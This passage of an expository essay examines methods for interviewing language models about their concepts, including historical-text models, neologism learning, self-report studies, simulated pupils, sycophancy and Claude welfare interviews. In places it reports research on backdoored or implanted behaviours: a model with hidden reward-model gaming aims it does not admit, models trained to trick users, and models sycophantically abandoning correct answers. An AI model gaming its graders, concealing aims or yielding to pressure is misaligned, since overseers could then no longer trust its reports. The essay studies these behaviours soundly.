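Period writings can then show whether the answers are typical, but experts of the time did not all agree. *Lorentz, Poincare, Einstein, and the Genesis of the Theory of Special Relativity* (2025) describes how the physicist Henri Poincaré said in 1904 that "perhaps the ether will be rejected as useless", though he kept it for the time being. Albert Einstein did without it a year later. Answers from a model with a 1913 cut-off could therefore express doubt about the ether even if no later text had leaked into its training data, and a 1930 model's training data covers 25 years of writing about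 relativity. A model with an earlier cut-off would be better for this interview.

Nobody seems to have published a systematic interview of this kind with a model trained on old texts. Most evidence about these models' outlook consists of single answers that their makers, users or journalists picked out.

### More than one "now"

Some of those answers don't fit the model's cut-off date of 1930. When asked about 2026, Talkie described a Europe of a billion people, with steamships connecting London and New York in ten days. Ten days was a fast crossing around 1850, but by 1929 the liner *Bremen* had crossed the Atlantic in under five.

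Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data* quotes an answer from Talkie that describes talking pictures as "interesting chiefly as a novelty" and predicts that they will never replace silent films. Hollywood had almost stopped making silent films by the end of 1930, so this view dates from a few years earlier.

David Duvenaud, one of Talkie's makers, told readers that, as far as the team could tell, the model can't identify its own cut-off date, which would explain these answers. The training texts span many decades, and each was written as if its own date were the present, so the model may have no consistent basis for determining what counts as recent.

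Talkie has also given different answers about whether there would be another world war. It told The Decoder's reporter that one was unlikely because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away", but also warned of "smouldering animosities". In another user's test, it predicted a war in 1936. People in 1930 held both views, so period writings would support either answer. To find out whether Talkie has a view of its own, someone would have to repeat the question in many sessions and then ask related questions about armies, treaties and trade.

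TypewriterLM's definitions are similarly mixed. Luo and colleagues asked it about nine words whose meanings changed during the Industrial Revolution. It defined a wheel as a disk "revolved by a locomotive" but a coach as a vehicle drawn by two horses, even though its definition of "train" mentioned passenger coaches. These answers need not conflict, because people in the nineteenth century used "coach" for both horse-drawn vehicles and railway carriages. Asking whether a particular railway carriage was a coach would have revealed more than asking for a definition.

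A model trained on old texts is therefore more like one of Watts's composite descriptions of pupils than like a single pupil. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), a study in which people talked with a historical model, warns against treating such a model as a person sampled from the past. The surviving texts also underrepresent everyday speech and marginalised groups.

### Scoring style and substance separately

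*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) makes the most systematic comparison with period writings. It takes 866 questions and their answers from 187 English-language texts published between 1831 and 1930, including diaries, textbooks, trial records and novels. Each question specifies a context, such as an American encyclopedia of 1897, because people of the same period disagreed.

One question asks how central the British politician Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India. The reference answer comes from a 1922 history by Baman Das Basu, an Indian nationalist, who credited Indians with introducing Western education before Macaulay intervened. A colonial commission of 1882 had written that Macaulay's advocacy was decisive. Both accounts are authentic, but only the first fits Basu's outlook.

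The researchers trained two small models to judge style. One estimated when a passage was written, and the other judged whether a person or a language model wrote it. To judge substance, Claude compared the answers with the period texts and with wrong answers of varying quality. A score of 100 for style means the answers look like real passages from the right date. The knowledge column covers facts, inferences and knowing when to decline a question, and the last column covers writing from a particular point of view.

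| Model | Style: date | Style: human author | Knowledge | Point of view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, chat version | 87.7 | 32.1 | 22.6 | 32.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.8 | 11.9 | 68.9 | 44.0 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned | 98.9 | 88.4 | 62.7 | 53.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.3 | 23.7 | 96.1 | 71.4 |

Fine-tuning made GPT-4.1 sound far more authentic but slightly reduced its knowledge score. Its score on filling gaps in period texts also fell, from 65.6 to 38.9. A model can sound more authentic while knowing less about the period, so an interviewer shouldn't take a convincing Victorian voice as evidence of Victorian ideas.

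Talkie's low scores for substance may have more to do with ability than outlook. To check whether the scores depended on context, Underwood and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the right questions with the wrong contexts. Its point-of-view score fell from 68.0 to 54.3, which shows that context matters. But Talkie scored only 32.9 even with the right contexts, so much of the score must reflect general competence.

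A second method avoids this problem by comparing the probability a model assigns to the period answer with the probabilities it assigns to the alternatives, so the model doesn't have to write anything. By this measure, the version of Talkie without chat training did best among the openly available models, choosing the period answer to 44.0 per cent of the knowledge questions. A model with the same design that Talkie's makers had trained on modern web text chose it for 34.1 per cent.

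This is the best evidence that old texts give a model more than a style. The gap was wider on the longer answers, but Talkie could have been responding mainly to their old-fashioned wording. But each question in the benchmark stands alone, so a model could do well by knowing many separate facts of the period without connecting them. The chat version, the one an interviewer would talk to, scored only 25.1 per cent on the same knowledge questions.

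A hobby model with 17.7 million parameters, trained on texts up to 1543, is an extreme case of style without substance. wal.sh's *presci-6L256d* prints a sample in convincing biblical prose about something "in the place of the temple, and the city of the temple of God". The model will also output the claim that the sun goes round the earth, but it can't sustain an argument for a paragraph, so the claim doesn't constrain the rest of its output.

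### Archaic bird names

A modern model can also start answering from an earlier century without being told to. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for birds. Afterwards, it often answered questions on unrelated subjects as if they had been asked in the nineteenth century. For instance, it named the electric telegraph as a major recent invention. Copies trained on modern bird names did not shift, so the age of the names caused the change.

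Other kinds of narrow training also affect answers outside the subject trained on. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) found that when models learned to give unsafe medical answers, their rate of unsafe answers about home repairs rose along roughly the same line in different models. Ordinary changes to the training settings generally could not limit this spread without also limiting what the models learned. The study did not test historical outlooks, but it makes the bird result seem less anomalous.

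The telegraph answer differs in content as well as style, because it presents the telegraph as new. One short rule, "it is the nineteenth century", could predict many such answers, but the answers may not fit a single date. The United States had 26 states in 1840 and 45 in 1900. If the model called the telegraph new and then said there were 45 states, it would be drawing on a general idea of the past rather than a particular date.

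To have an ether framework, the model would have to reason about light as people did in 1840, not just believe that it is 1840. Unlike Talkie, though, it had already learned modern physics. The questions about the jar and the earth's motion would be a good test of how it reasons, particularly if the interviewer never mentioned the ether or the date.

The model's picture of the nineteenth century may also come from modern books about the period. Underwood and colleagues found that recent models exaggerate whatever now seems odd about the past, putting too many "thees" and "thous" into dialogue and making female characters too pious. The interviewer should therefore ask questions that would be answered differently from period writings than from modern stereotypes. For example, there is little evidence for the popular story that Victorians covered piano legs for modesty. If the model advised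 a household with a new piano to do this, it would probably be drawing on a modern idea of the Victorians.

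## A new word taught to a model

Fine-tuning a model on outdated bird names changed its answers on many other subjects, which makes it hard to say exactly what the model learned. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2026) made a much smaller change in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. They added one invented word to a model's vocabulary, trained only that word, and then asked the model what the word meant. They call this neologism learning, after the term for a newly coined word.

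### Training one word

A language model has a list of numbers, called an embedding, for every word or piece of a word in its vocabulary. Hewitt and colleagues worked mainly with Gemma 3 4B and adjusted a single embedding in four steps:

1. They added a word such as "~wrong" and gave it an existing word's embedding as a starting point. For "~wrong", the starting word was "single".
2. They took ordinary questions and added the request "Give me a ~wrong answer."
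3. They paired a response that showed the intended behaviour with one that did not. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote the first kind on instruction, for example to get the facts wrong.
4. They adjusted the new embedding to make the first kind of response more probable and the second less, and changed nothing else.

Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, repeated the method on another small model, Mistral 7B, and give the formula for the last step. Let $\Delta(y)$ be the amount by which training has raised the log probability of a response $y$. If $y_c$ is the wanted response and $y_r$ the unwanted one, training minimises

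$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta[\Delta(y_c)-\Delta(y_r)]\big)-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\Delta(y_c)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant. The first part widens the gap between the two responses. The second stops the training from doing this merely by making both responses less probable and the unwanted one much less so.

Since the rest of the model stays the same, it answers as before whenever the new word is absent.

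Hewitt and colleagues trained words for seven behaviours: long answers, short answers, single-sentence answers, overuse of "like", flattery, refusals and wrong answers. Each is a concept in the sense used here, because it separates answers that fit from answers that don't. The researchers scored each word by how far it moved the model from its ordinary behaviour towards the training examples. If $b$ is the ordinary score, $t$ the score of the training examples and $x$ the score with the new word, the share of the gap closed is

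$$\frac{x-b}{t-b}$$

The model's ordinary answers averaged 787 words, and the short training examples averaged 90. When the request included the new word for short answers, answers averaged 54 words, which closed 105 per cent of the gap. Six of the seven new words closed at least 95 per cent of the gap, while the word for long answers closed only 37 per cent.

The words were less reliable when the request was worded differently. Five of them closed an average of 101 per cent of the gap with the wording used in training, but 75 per cent over a range of wordings. When the researchers trained for longer and on 16 wordings, some of them negative ("Give me a not ~wrong answer"), the average over a range of wordings rose to 96 per cent.

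### Twelve questions about "~wrong"

The researchers made four requests, each in three versions, to find out what each word meant to Gemma. One version was plain, one added "I am trying to understand your behavior", and one added that the questioner wanted to understand Gemma as a language model. The researchers also wrote the first few words of each reply, such as "Okay, ~wrong responses are characterized by", and let Gemma continue.

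| Request | Gemma's replies about "~wrong" |
|---|---|
| Give five synonyms | small, tiny, little, mini, micro (all three times) |
| Describe such responses | "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt"; truncated sentences or random characters; abbreviations and misspellings |
| Describe the sentiment of the reply | enthusiastic and slightly confused; friendly and helpful (twice) |
| Give an instruction that would cause the behaviour | pick a random word from a list that includes "banana"; explain how to build a self-aware AI from household materials; play a philosophical chatbot called Zenith |

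Only the descriptions in the second row come close, and they suggest garbled answers more than false ones.

One reason may be that all 12 questions ended with "Give me a ~wrong answer." If the word works, anything the model writes in reply may be wrong, including its description of the word. The same problem affected other words. When asked about the sentiment of its flattering replies, Gemma mostly flattered the questioner. Asking about the word without also requesting the behaviour would be cleaner, though the word might still influence the reply.

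### Swapping the description for the word

The researchers tested the replies by replacing the new word with the model's own account of it and measuring whether this produced the expected behaviour, a method they call plug-in evaluation. A synonym replaced the word directly, as in "Give me an unrivaled answer." For a longer account, Gemini 2.5 Flash read the 12 replies, along with Gemma's replies to nearly identical questions without the new word, and condensed them into an instruction.

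The table shows the percentage of the gap that each version closed, calculated from the average scores.

| Behaviour | New word | Longer description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 37 | 39 | 24 ("voluminous") |
| Short answers | 105 | 110 | 58 ("identical") |
| Single sentence | 98 | 98 | 86 ("statement") |
| Overuse of "like" | 103 | 32 | 5 ("single") |
| Flattery | 103 | 100 | 33 ("unparalleled") |
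| Refusal | 95 | 76 | 44 ("nonfunctional") |
| Wrong answers | 103 | 127 | 24 ("tiny") |

The longer descriptions did about as well as the trained words on five behaviours, worse on refusals and much worse on "like". Even the partial success with "like" may not reflect self-description. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini detected how often the word appeared in Gemma's replies, which an outside reader could do without Gemma describing itself.

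The highest score is also misleading. The instruction for wrong answers was to reply with a randomly chosen word or a string of random characters and to avoid complete sentences. Such replies are certainly incorrect, and the grading model gave them 9.3 out of 10 for wrongness, compared with 7.6 for the training examples. But Gemini wrote the training examples after being told to make the answer factually wrong or fatally flawed, so most were presumably readable answers with false content. If asked for the capital of France, a model following the first instruction might answer "purple", while a training example would give an answer like "Lyon".

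A description can therefore pass the test if it leads to the same score as the word but different behaviour, just as two different haiku rules can agree on badly chosen poems. A stricter test would also check whether the description and the word produce similar answers.

### "Give me a lack answer"

The idea for the test came from an early experiment described in *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, an account of the project on a Columbia University site. Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym for the word trained on single-sentence answers. The researchers had hoped for "short" or "concise" and took this for a negative result. Then they asked for a tiramisu recipe and added, "Give me a lack answer." The recipe read, "Okay. Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat."

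Asking for a single-sentence answer did not produce the same terse tone, so "lack" described the trained word better than the researchers' own label. "Lack" also made a much larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, answer more briefly. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms, because people see them as unrelated but they have similar effects in models.

This would fit an argument that Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim made before the larger study, in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025). They start from the premise that people and machines have different concepts. If so, the nearest English word for a machine's concept may always be slightly off, and people need new words both for machine concepts and for the human concepts they want to teach machines. "Lack" might then mark a category of answer that English has no word for, close to "terse, with most of the usual content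 missing".

But "lack" isn't very alien, since people can see why an answer that lacks things would be short. Gemma's explanation, that the invented word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", was also nonsense. The nine other synonyms it listed included "no", "zero" and "void". The odd grammar of "a lack answer" might encourage a clipped reply, but an odd noun isn't enough on its own. In the later experiment, "a record answer" barely changed the average number of sentences, from 42.9 to 42.8.

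Some of the other synonyms may come from the starting word, "single", which was also the starting word for "~wrong". Gemma's synonyms for the "like" word were "solitary", "lone", "isolated", "single" and "alone", and after listing them it began one reply by discussing the concept of "single". These synonyms closed at most 5 per cent of the gap, so they seem to be left over from an embedding that training had only partly changed. "Unmatched", "unrivaled" and "unique", offered for flattery, may have a similar origin, since something single is one of a kind.

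Park and colleagues started from the word "general" and got more ordinary results. They trained one word for answers under 50 words and another for answers suited to schoolchildren. The model's synonyms for the first included "brief" and "succinct", and for the second "childlike" and "simple". They also used a different model and mostly different behaviours, so the starting word may not explain the difference. Their model occasionally described the children's word with invented words such as "poornessily". Park and colleagues suspect that these were failed attempts at the trained word itself, which had hardly ever appeared in the model's training responses. Hewitt and colleagues had blocked their model from writing the new words.

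The vocabulary words nearest to a trained embedding are poor evidence of what it does. *Prompt Waywardness* (2021) examined trained lists of numbers that steer a model towards a task, much as the new embeddings do. It showed that such a list can solve one task while the words nearest to it describe a different or even contradictory one, with performance falling by less than 2 per cent. Having the model describe the embedding can work better. In *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts* (2024), Ramati, Gottesman and Geva often obtained accurate descriptions this way, and the descriptions became more faithful as performance on the task improved.

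Even an accurate self-description need not involve anything like looking inward. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) studied models fine-tuned to take risky gambles, write insecure code or trick a user into saying a particular word. For each behaviour, adding a single list of numbers to the original model's activations was enough to make it describe itself as behaving that way, in 100 per cent of answers about gambling, 87 per cent about code, and 61 to 66 per cent about the word game. A push towards "risk" might make a model both choose gambles and answer "risk" when asked what it prefers. Each list also barely worked outside its own subject, so the lists don't seem to switch on a general ability to examine oneself.

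An interviewer can still treat these descriptions as hypotheses, and some of them predict the model's behaviour well. But the researchers chose the concepts in these tests and could already name them. Hewitt and colleagues did train a word for a stranger concept: answers to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than it does to a reference answer. The word produced such answers 67 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent when the model saw five examples instead. A good description of that word would be much better evidence that the method can express an unfamiliar concept in English.

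### Can fine-tuned models describe what they learned?

Ordinary fine-tuning changes many more parameters than training one embedding does, and it doesn't introduce a new word to ask about. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (Agarwal, 2026) tested whether a model could still report a simple rule it had learned this way, which was to avoid garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar.

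Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, first wrote recipes for 900 dishes. Agarwal replaced each banned ingredient with a fixed substitute, such as olive oil for butter, and fine-tuned the model on the edited recipes. The training text never mentioned a ban. Agarwal then asked the model several questions about 100 new dishes. The table gives averages over three training runs.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
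|---|---|---|
| Model's own ingredients leave out all five | 4% | 90% |
| Model includes at least one when asked what a professional chef would use | 93% | 36% |
| Banned ingredients it names as ones it avoids | 0.48 of 5 | 0.16 of 5 |

The model followed the rule but became worse at stating it. The maximum score of five was too much to expect, because the question asked for ingredients that a traditional chef would use in that dish, and few dishes need all five. But the dishes were the same both times, so this doesn't explain the fall in the score. Adding 20 training examples in which the model listed its banned ingredients didn't change the last score.

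The second row suggests why. The model seems to have learned to stop writing "garlic", rather than a rule that it should cook without garlic while other people may use it. To report the ban, it would have to write the words it had learned to suppress. Training the model with higher rewards for recipes with fewer banned ingredients made this worse. Compliance was about the same, but the model named only 0.07 ingredients and included one in the chef's list for 14 per cent of dishes.

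Agarwal argues that the model could still predict its own behaviour, because its statements about what it would use matched its recipes 88 per cent of the time. However, the model in that test left garlic out of only 19 per cent of its recipes. The trained model leaves out all five ingredients, including garlic, about 90 per cent of the time, so the test probably used a different model, perhaps the untrained one.

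A model's accurate self-description may also be accurate about language models in general. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked 12 models to predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations, including how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user objected. The correlation between predictions and behaviour was 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions, but asking about "capable AI agents in general" instead of the model itself did just as well, at 0.28. An interviewer can ask the generic question too, to check whether a description is specific to the model.

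Models can be trained to give better reports of their own behaviour. For *Introspection Adapters* (2026), Shenoy, Yang and colleagues implanted known behaviours in hundreds of copies of a model, then trained one small add-on that made each copy describe its own. Copies of Qwen3 models described their implanted behaviours less than 10 per cent of the time without the add-on. With it, the rate was 38 per cent for the smallest model and 77 per cent for the largest, measured on copies that were not used to train the add-on.

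How well this works depends heavily on the behaviour. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tried this kind of add-on on seven other implanted behaviours, and the rate of correct reports ranged from 100 per cent to zero. Where the rate was zero, the model described a wrong behaviour more than 95 per cent of the time, and someone who didn't already know the answer could not have told these reports from correct ones. Kutsyk and Zieliński's own method, which trains a separate add-on on each model's fine-tuning data, detected all seven behaviours and roughly halved the rate of false reports.

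Shenoy and colleagues also tested a model with 52 related behaviours, nearly all of which served one hidden aim, getting high scores from the program that grades answers during training. With the add-on, the model admitted to 16 of the behaviours, up from two, but never mentioned the aim that connected them. The add-on had learned to report only one behaviour per model, so the omission may be a limit of its training. Still, an interviewer who relied on these reports would have found separate habits and missed the framework.

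## How interviewing a model differs from interviewing a student

Osborne and Gilbert could assume that the same student answered every card in an interview, but an interviewer can't be as sure that a language model will keep to one role. The model has learned from text by millions of people, and it can write as a physics tutor in one session and as a puzzled nine-year-old in the next. The system prompt may set the role, or a question may suggest one by accident. Tajinder used all three of his explanations as himself, but a model may use an alternative idea only while it is in a particular role.

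### Playing a pupil with a misconception

Some trainee teachers now practise on language models that play pupils. This works only if the simulated pupil keeps its misconception, so education researchers have tested whether models can do that.

In *Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?*, Yeltekin and Bauer (2026) gave 13 models 60 questions about short Python programs, two for each of 30 misconceptions that beginners have. One program checks whether a list has any entries and whether the first entry is 1. Python skips the second check if the first fails, so an empty list causes no error. A beginner who thinks Python always runs both checks would expect an error. Yeltekin and Bauer told each model which misconception to have and counted how often it chose the matching answer.

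Claude Opus 5 chose the answer that fit the misconception on 58 of the 60 questions, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so on 57. The weakest model, Qwen2.5 7B, chose it on only 23 and gave the right answer on 33. Training on correct code seems to make it harder for a model to keep playing someone who holds the misconception. The general version of Qwen3 30B followed the misconception on 52 questions, but the version specialised for coding did so on only 27. In its written reasoning, the coding version started from the misconception and then switched to solving the problem.

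Half of the questions were true-or-false, so a model could give the answer that matches the misconception just by answering incorrectly. Opus 5 also picked the matching wrong answer on nearly all the multiple-choice questions, which is better evidence that it was following the misconception. But two questions per misconception are too few to show that a model can apply one coherently.

Models stay in the role of a student much less reliably when a teacher replies. In *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026) had seven models play students who had given a wrong answer to a maths problem. Suppose a student works out 182 − 125 as 63 by taking the smaller digit from the larger in each column. A hint about borrowing from the tens might correct the student, but a hint about something else shouldn't. The table shows how often two of the models changed to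 the right answer on one set of arithmetic problems.

| Teacher's feedback | Llama 3.3 70B (%) | GPT-OSS-120B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses the student's misconception | 91 | 96 |
| Addresses a different misconception | 89 | 94 |
| Only says that the answer is wrong | 73 | 93 |

The researchers summarise this in a score. If $F_T$, $F_M$ and $F_G$ are the proportions in the three rows, from top to bottom, the score is

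$$F_T - \tfrac{1}{2}(F_M + F_G)$$

A student who responded only to the relevant hint would score 1, but Llama scored 0.10 and GPT-OSS about 0.02. Five of the seven models changed to the right answer at least 92 per cent of the time, whatever the feedback. Any objection seems to have prompted them to solve the problem properly.

The test was somewhat unfair, because the researchers gave the models the wrong answer but not the misconception behind it. The researchers also didn't compare the models with children, some of whom would find their own mistake if a teacher told them to try again. However, when the researchers first asked the models to explain the wrong answer, several gave a coherent explanation that matched the misconception, then abandoned it just as readily.

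Further training helped one small model, Qwen3-4B, stay in the role. Its score on the arithmetic problems rose by 0.555 after Do and colleagues fine-tuned it on examples of students who responded selectively. So an idea that survives irrelevant objections may still be part of a role that someone trained the model to play.

Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026), in *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, studied conversations between teachers and simulated primary-school pupils. They collected 130 in which the pupil had departed from its written profile at least once, usually by showing too much knowledge rather than too little. They then took some of the teachers' remarks that had led to these departures and put them to the model again in four ways. The table gives the percentage of GPT-5.3's replies that departed from the profile.

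| What the model received | Subtraction lesson | Science lesson |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's remark alone | 61.7 | 21.6 |
| The remark, with the earlier conversation in the system prompt | 90.0 | 47.1 |
| The remark, after a replay of the earlier conversation | 88.3 | 37.3 |
| The remark, after a new version of the conversation with the model's own replies | 70.0 | 33.3 |

These figures don't measure how often simulated pupils slip in general, since the researchers chose remarks that had already caused GPT-5.3 to slip. This may also exaggerate the effect of conversation, because replaying the conversation recreates the circumstances of the original slip. But most of the other model configurations also slipped more when given the conversation, and this explanation is weaker for them.

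The results seem to conflict on whether more capable models are better at playing a student. In the study by Do and colleagues, stronger problem-solvers abandoned the role more, while Yeltekin and Bauer, like Xu and colleagues, generally found that more capable models kept to it better. The instructions may explain the difference, because only the latter two groups told the models what the misconception was. Extra reasoning didn't help in either of the studies with teachers. In Xu and colleagues' longer conversations, GPT-5.5 slipped out of the role more often with high reasoning effort than with none.

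An interviewer can't find out whether a character's answers draw on facts it shouldn't know by asking the character what it knows. *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (2026) studies models that answer surveys as imaginary people, and finds that facts these people couldn't know affect their answers. Yet when the researchers told a character that it had never heard of a real item, the character never claimed to know the item. This shows only that the model followed the instruction, since the same simulation produces both the denial and the survey answers.

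Asking a model to play a pupil can therefore mislead an interviewer in two ways. A model that plays the role well can appear to have an alternative concept that it never uses outside the role. If the model doesn't stay in the role, its answers can seem inconsistent even when the idea it is portraying is coherent.

### Pressure from the interviewer

Children also give answers that they wouldn't have given unprompted. In Taber's account, some researchers, including Joan Solomon, suspected that children sometimes make up an idea on the spot because of the social pressure of being questioned. Johnson and Gott objected that assuming children have ideas doesn't justify treating every reply as one of them. Their objection applies at least as much to chatbots, which will answer almost any question.

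Training also gives chatbots a tendency to side with the user, known as sycophancy. Developers often train them on people's judgements of which replies are better, and people tend to like agreement. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which asking "Are you sure?" changed 46 per cent of answers, averaged over ten models and seven tasks. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), other studies found that chat models dropped between 10 and 80 per cent of their correct answers when challenged in this way, depending on the model and the wording. Most of these experiments date from 2023 and 2024, so the rates may not hold for current models.

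Interviews usually last several rounds, and repeated pressure sways a model more than a single remark does. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports a test of three models, using only questions that each model answered correctly even when the researchers swapped the answer options. All three gave in to a wrong opinion more often when the user pressed it over several rounds.

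A changed answer isn't always a surrender, though. If a model is right on a proportion $a$ of questions, and pushback makes it drop a proportion $c$ of its right answers and correct a proportion $r$ of its wrong ones, its accuracy changes by

$$(1-a)r - ac$$

A model that starts with 80 per cent of its answers right and abandons a tenth of those will still improve overall if it corrects more than 40 per cent of its mistakes. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that when models had enough space to reason, correcting mistakes became a larger effect than giving in. When they couldn't finish reasoning, the two effects rose and fell together.

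Pressure from an interviewer pushes a model's answers towards whatever the interviewer seems to believe, which is a problem for someone looking for alternative concepts. Suppose a model uses "force" to mean momentum and the interviewer objects. The model may switch to the textbook meaning because it has reconsidered or because it is deferring, but either way it stops using the alternative meaning. If the interviewer had argued for the momentum meaning instead, a deferential model might have adopted it.

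Measuring how easily a model gives in to a user takes more than one number. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) compares how models respond when users state an opinion and when users dispute the model's answer. It finds almost no relation between the models' rankings in the two cases, so a model that ignores hints may still abandon its answer when contradicted.

### Eleos AI's interviews with Claude

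In 2025, Eleos AI Research, which studies whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally, interviewed Claude Opus 4 at length about its nature and welfare. Anthropic, Claude's developer, published Eleos's summary in the system card, the technical report released with the model. No group of experts can give a canonical answer to whether Claude is conscious, but the interviews are a good test of how much framing can change a model's answers.

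By default, Claude said it was uncertain. Small changes to the prompt could make it say that it had been hiding the truth and that "I am a person". Other changes made it largely dismiss the idea of its own welfare, with statements such as "We're sophisticated pattern-matching systems, not conscious beings." Eleos doesn't report how often this happened.

Framing also affected less dramatic answers. When Eleos asked Claude whether it consented to being released to the public, Claude often responded with a request for more information. If the question mentioned AI welfare, the responses contained requests for welfare tests, monitoring and independent representation. If not, they contained requests for safety guarantees, openness with users and better accuracy. An interviewer who used only one wording could have made a neat list of Claude's priorities that the answers to the other wording would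 have contradicted.

Eleos repeated the exercise in 2026 with a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, and found it significantly less suggestible. This time Eleos conducted 259 interviews by hand. Anthropic also had another Claude model conduct about 50 interviews on each of 17 topics, such as Claude's lack of long-term memory. A language model that compared the answers rated them highly consistent. In a separate test, some interviewers steered Mythos towards positive answers and others towards negative ones. Mythos was "somewhat swayed" but usually kept its main position.

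Steadier answers aren't necessarily better evidence of a settled concept. Eleos found that the answers closely matched a section on Claude's nature in the document that Anthropic uses to train Claude's character. In *Opus 4.7 Part 3 Model Welfare*, a critic makes a similar complaint about a later model, arguing that it responds to welfare questions as though Anthropic had trained it on how to answer them. Claude Opus 4.6 began 54 per cent of its answers to one set of questions about its circumstances with the words "This is a question I".

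Mythos's choices were sometimes a useful check on what it said. It told Eleos that it preferred creative and complex tasks, but it didn't pick them over concrete and simple ones when it had the choice. Among harmless tasks, its stated preferences only weakly predicted its choices. This resembles the difference between reciting a definition and classifying the cards. If Eleos had only asked Mythos what it preferred, it would have found a more coherent set of preferences than the one that guided Mythos's choices.

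### An interviewee who has read the test

Unlike the children who looked at the golf ball, a language model has probably seen many papers about misconceptions, along with published tests and their answers. It may recognise a question and give the accepted answer, then apply a different rule to a case that nobody has written about. Familiar questions therefore tend to make a model's concepts look more canonical than they are.

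In Yeltekin and Bauer's study, GPT-5.6 Sol was given a question and a wrong answer. It correctly described the underlying misconception 92 per cent of the time, and picked it from a list of 30 in 59 of 60 cases. So a model that gives a classic wrong answer may also be able to name the misconception behind it, which few children could do. If a question reads like part of a study of children, the model might even produce the kind of answer quoted in such studies.

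It is easier to show that a test was in a model's training data than to show that this affected the model's answers. Anthropic searched Mythos's training data for CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts, and found most of the questions together with their answers. It then altered 100 of the questions or charts so that the right answers changed. Mythos and two competing models scored higher on the altered versions than on the originals, which suggests that memorised answers hadn't helped much. Anthropic had also found many of the images from another test, MMMU-Pro, in the training data, and left that test out of its results because it couldn't make enough comparable variants.

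This is reassuring about the scores on one test. But reading charts is a skill, and memory may matter more for a question such as whether friction is a force, which the model can answer by repeating a sentence from a textbook. Tufino and colleagues avoided this problem by using questions that had never been online.

### No childhood and no diary

A nine-year-old has formed ideas about force over years of pushing, throwing and catching things. Guy Claxton, whom Taber cites, thought that children often develop small local theories in response to particular experiences or needs. An interviewer who knows what a child has done and studied can reasonably guess where an idea came from, and can also ask the child.

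A model learned about golf balls from text. If an interviewer asks where it got an idea, it can write a plausible story about a physics lesson it never attended. The interviewer may find the story persuasive because the same story from a child would be good evidence.

When Tajinder's explanations changed between interviews, he had usually had some chemistry lessons in the meantime. The same version of a model learns nothing between sessions unless the service stores notes from earlier chats, so it would be a mistake to read a change in its answers as development.

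A psychiatrist assessed Mythos for Anthropic over around 20 hours, in blocks of four to six hours, and the model kept no memory between blocks. The psychiatrist reported that Mythos regulated its emotions better as the sessions progressed. In a patient, this might be the start of a lasting change, but any improvement in Mythos within a block would have depended on the transcript so far, and the next block would have begun without that transcript. Anthropic lists the model's lack of continuity and of an ordinary life history among the assessment's limitations.

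Developers train models in stages, and some publish the intermediate versions, so researchers can question the same model before and after it learned to chat. An interviewer can't go back and question a student at a younger age. The studies reviewed in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* differ on when sycophancy begins. In one, small models that had not yet had chat training already abandoned their answers about half the time when challenged. In another, giving in became more common mainly when developers trained models on people's preferences between replies.

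### A repeatable interviewee

According to Taber, researchers often had only one chance to question each learner. Even Tajinder, who was interviewed 23 times, carried what he had said and thought in one interview into the next. A model, by contrast, can start each interview from the same point.

Interviewing a model many times can measure tendencies that a single interview would miss. Suppose a model calls friction a force in 70 per cent of sessions. One session would probably give the impression of a firm view. A hundred sessions would usually estimate the rate to within about 9 percentage points, and a thousand to within about 3. However, even a thousand sessions with one model don't show what other models would answer.

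An interviewer can also rerun a conversation with a model and change only one thing. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* replayed the same question and answer with the user's objection deleted. If the model changes its answer just as often without the objection, the objection wasn't the cause. An interviewer can't take back an objection to a child and see how the child would have answered without it.

Researchers can copy a model, train only the copy, and ask both the same questions, as Do and colleagues did with their simulated students. With children, they would need two groups and could not be sure that the groups were alike.

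Researchers with access to a model's parameters can also measure its internal activity. Anthropic asked Mythos 450 questions about its circumstances and used linear probes to measure how strongly it represented various emotions. It then compared these readings with the emotions another model detected in the written answers. The two agreed only moderately, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.46. Some answers read as calm while the probes detected strongly negative emotions, mostly when Mythos was describing a feeling without expressing it. The probes respond to the emotions of anyone mentioned in the text, so the mismatch doesn't show that Mythos was hiding something, but it does give an interviewer a reason to ask more about those answers.

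### Is a model enough like a student?

Some researchers think that methods designed for people are a good starting point. *Assessing the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models* (2025) adapts the concept inventory to models, with a list of 51 misconceptions about software security. It argues that the pattern of wrong answers can reveal persistent misunderstandings that a count of mistakes would miss. Anthropic's stated reason for employing a psychiatrist is that Claude behaves like a person in many ways, so methods for assessing people may reveal something about it.

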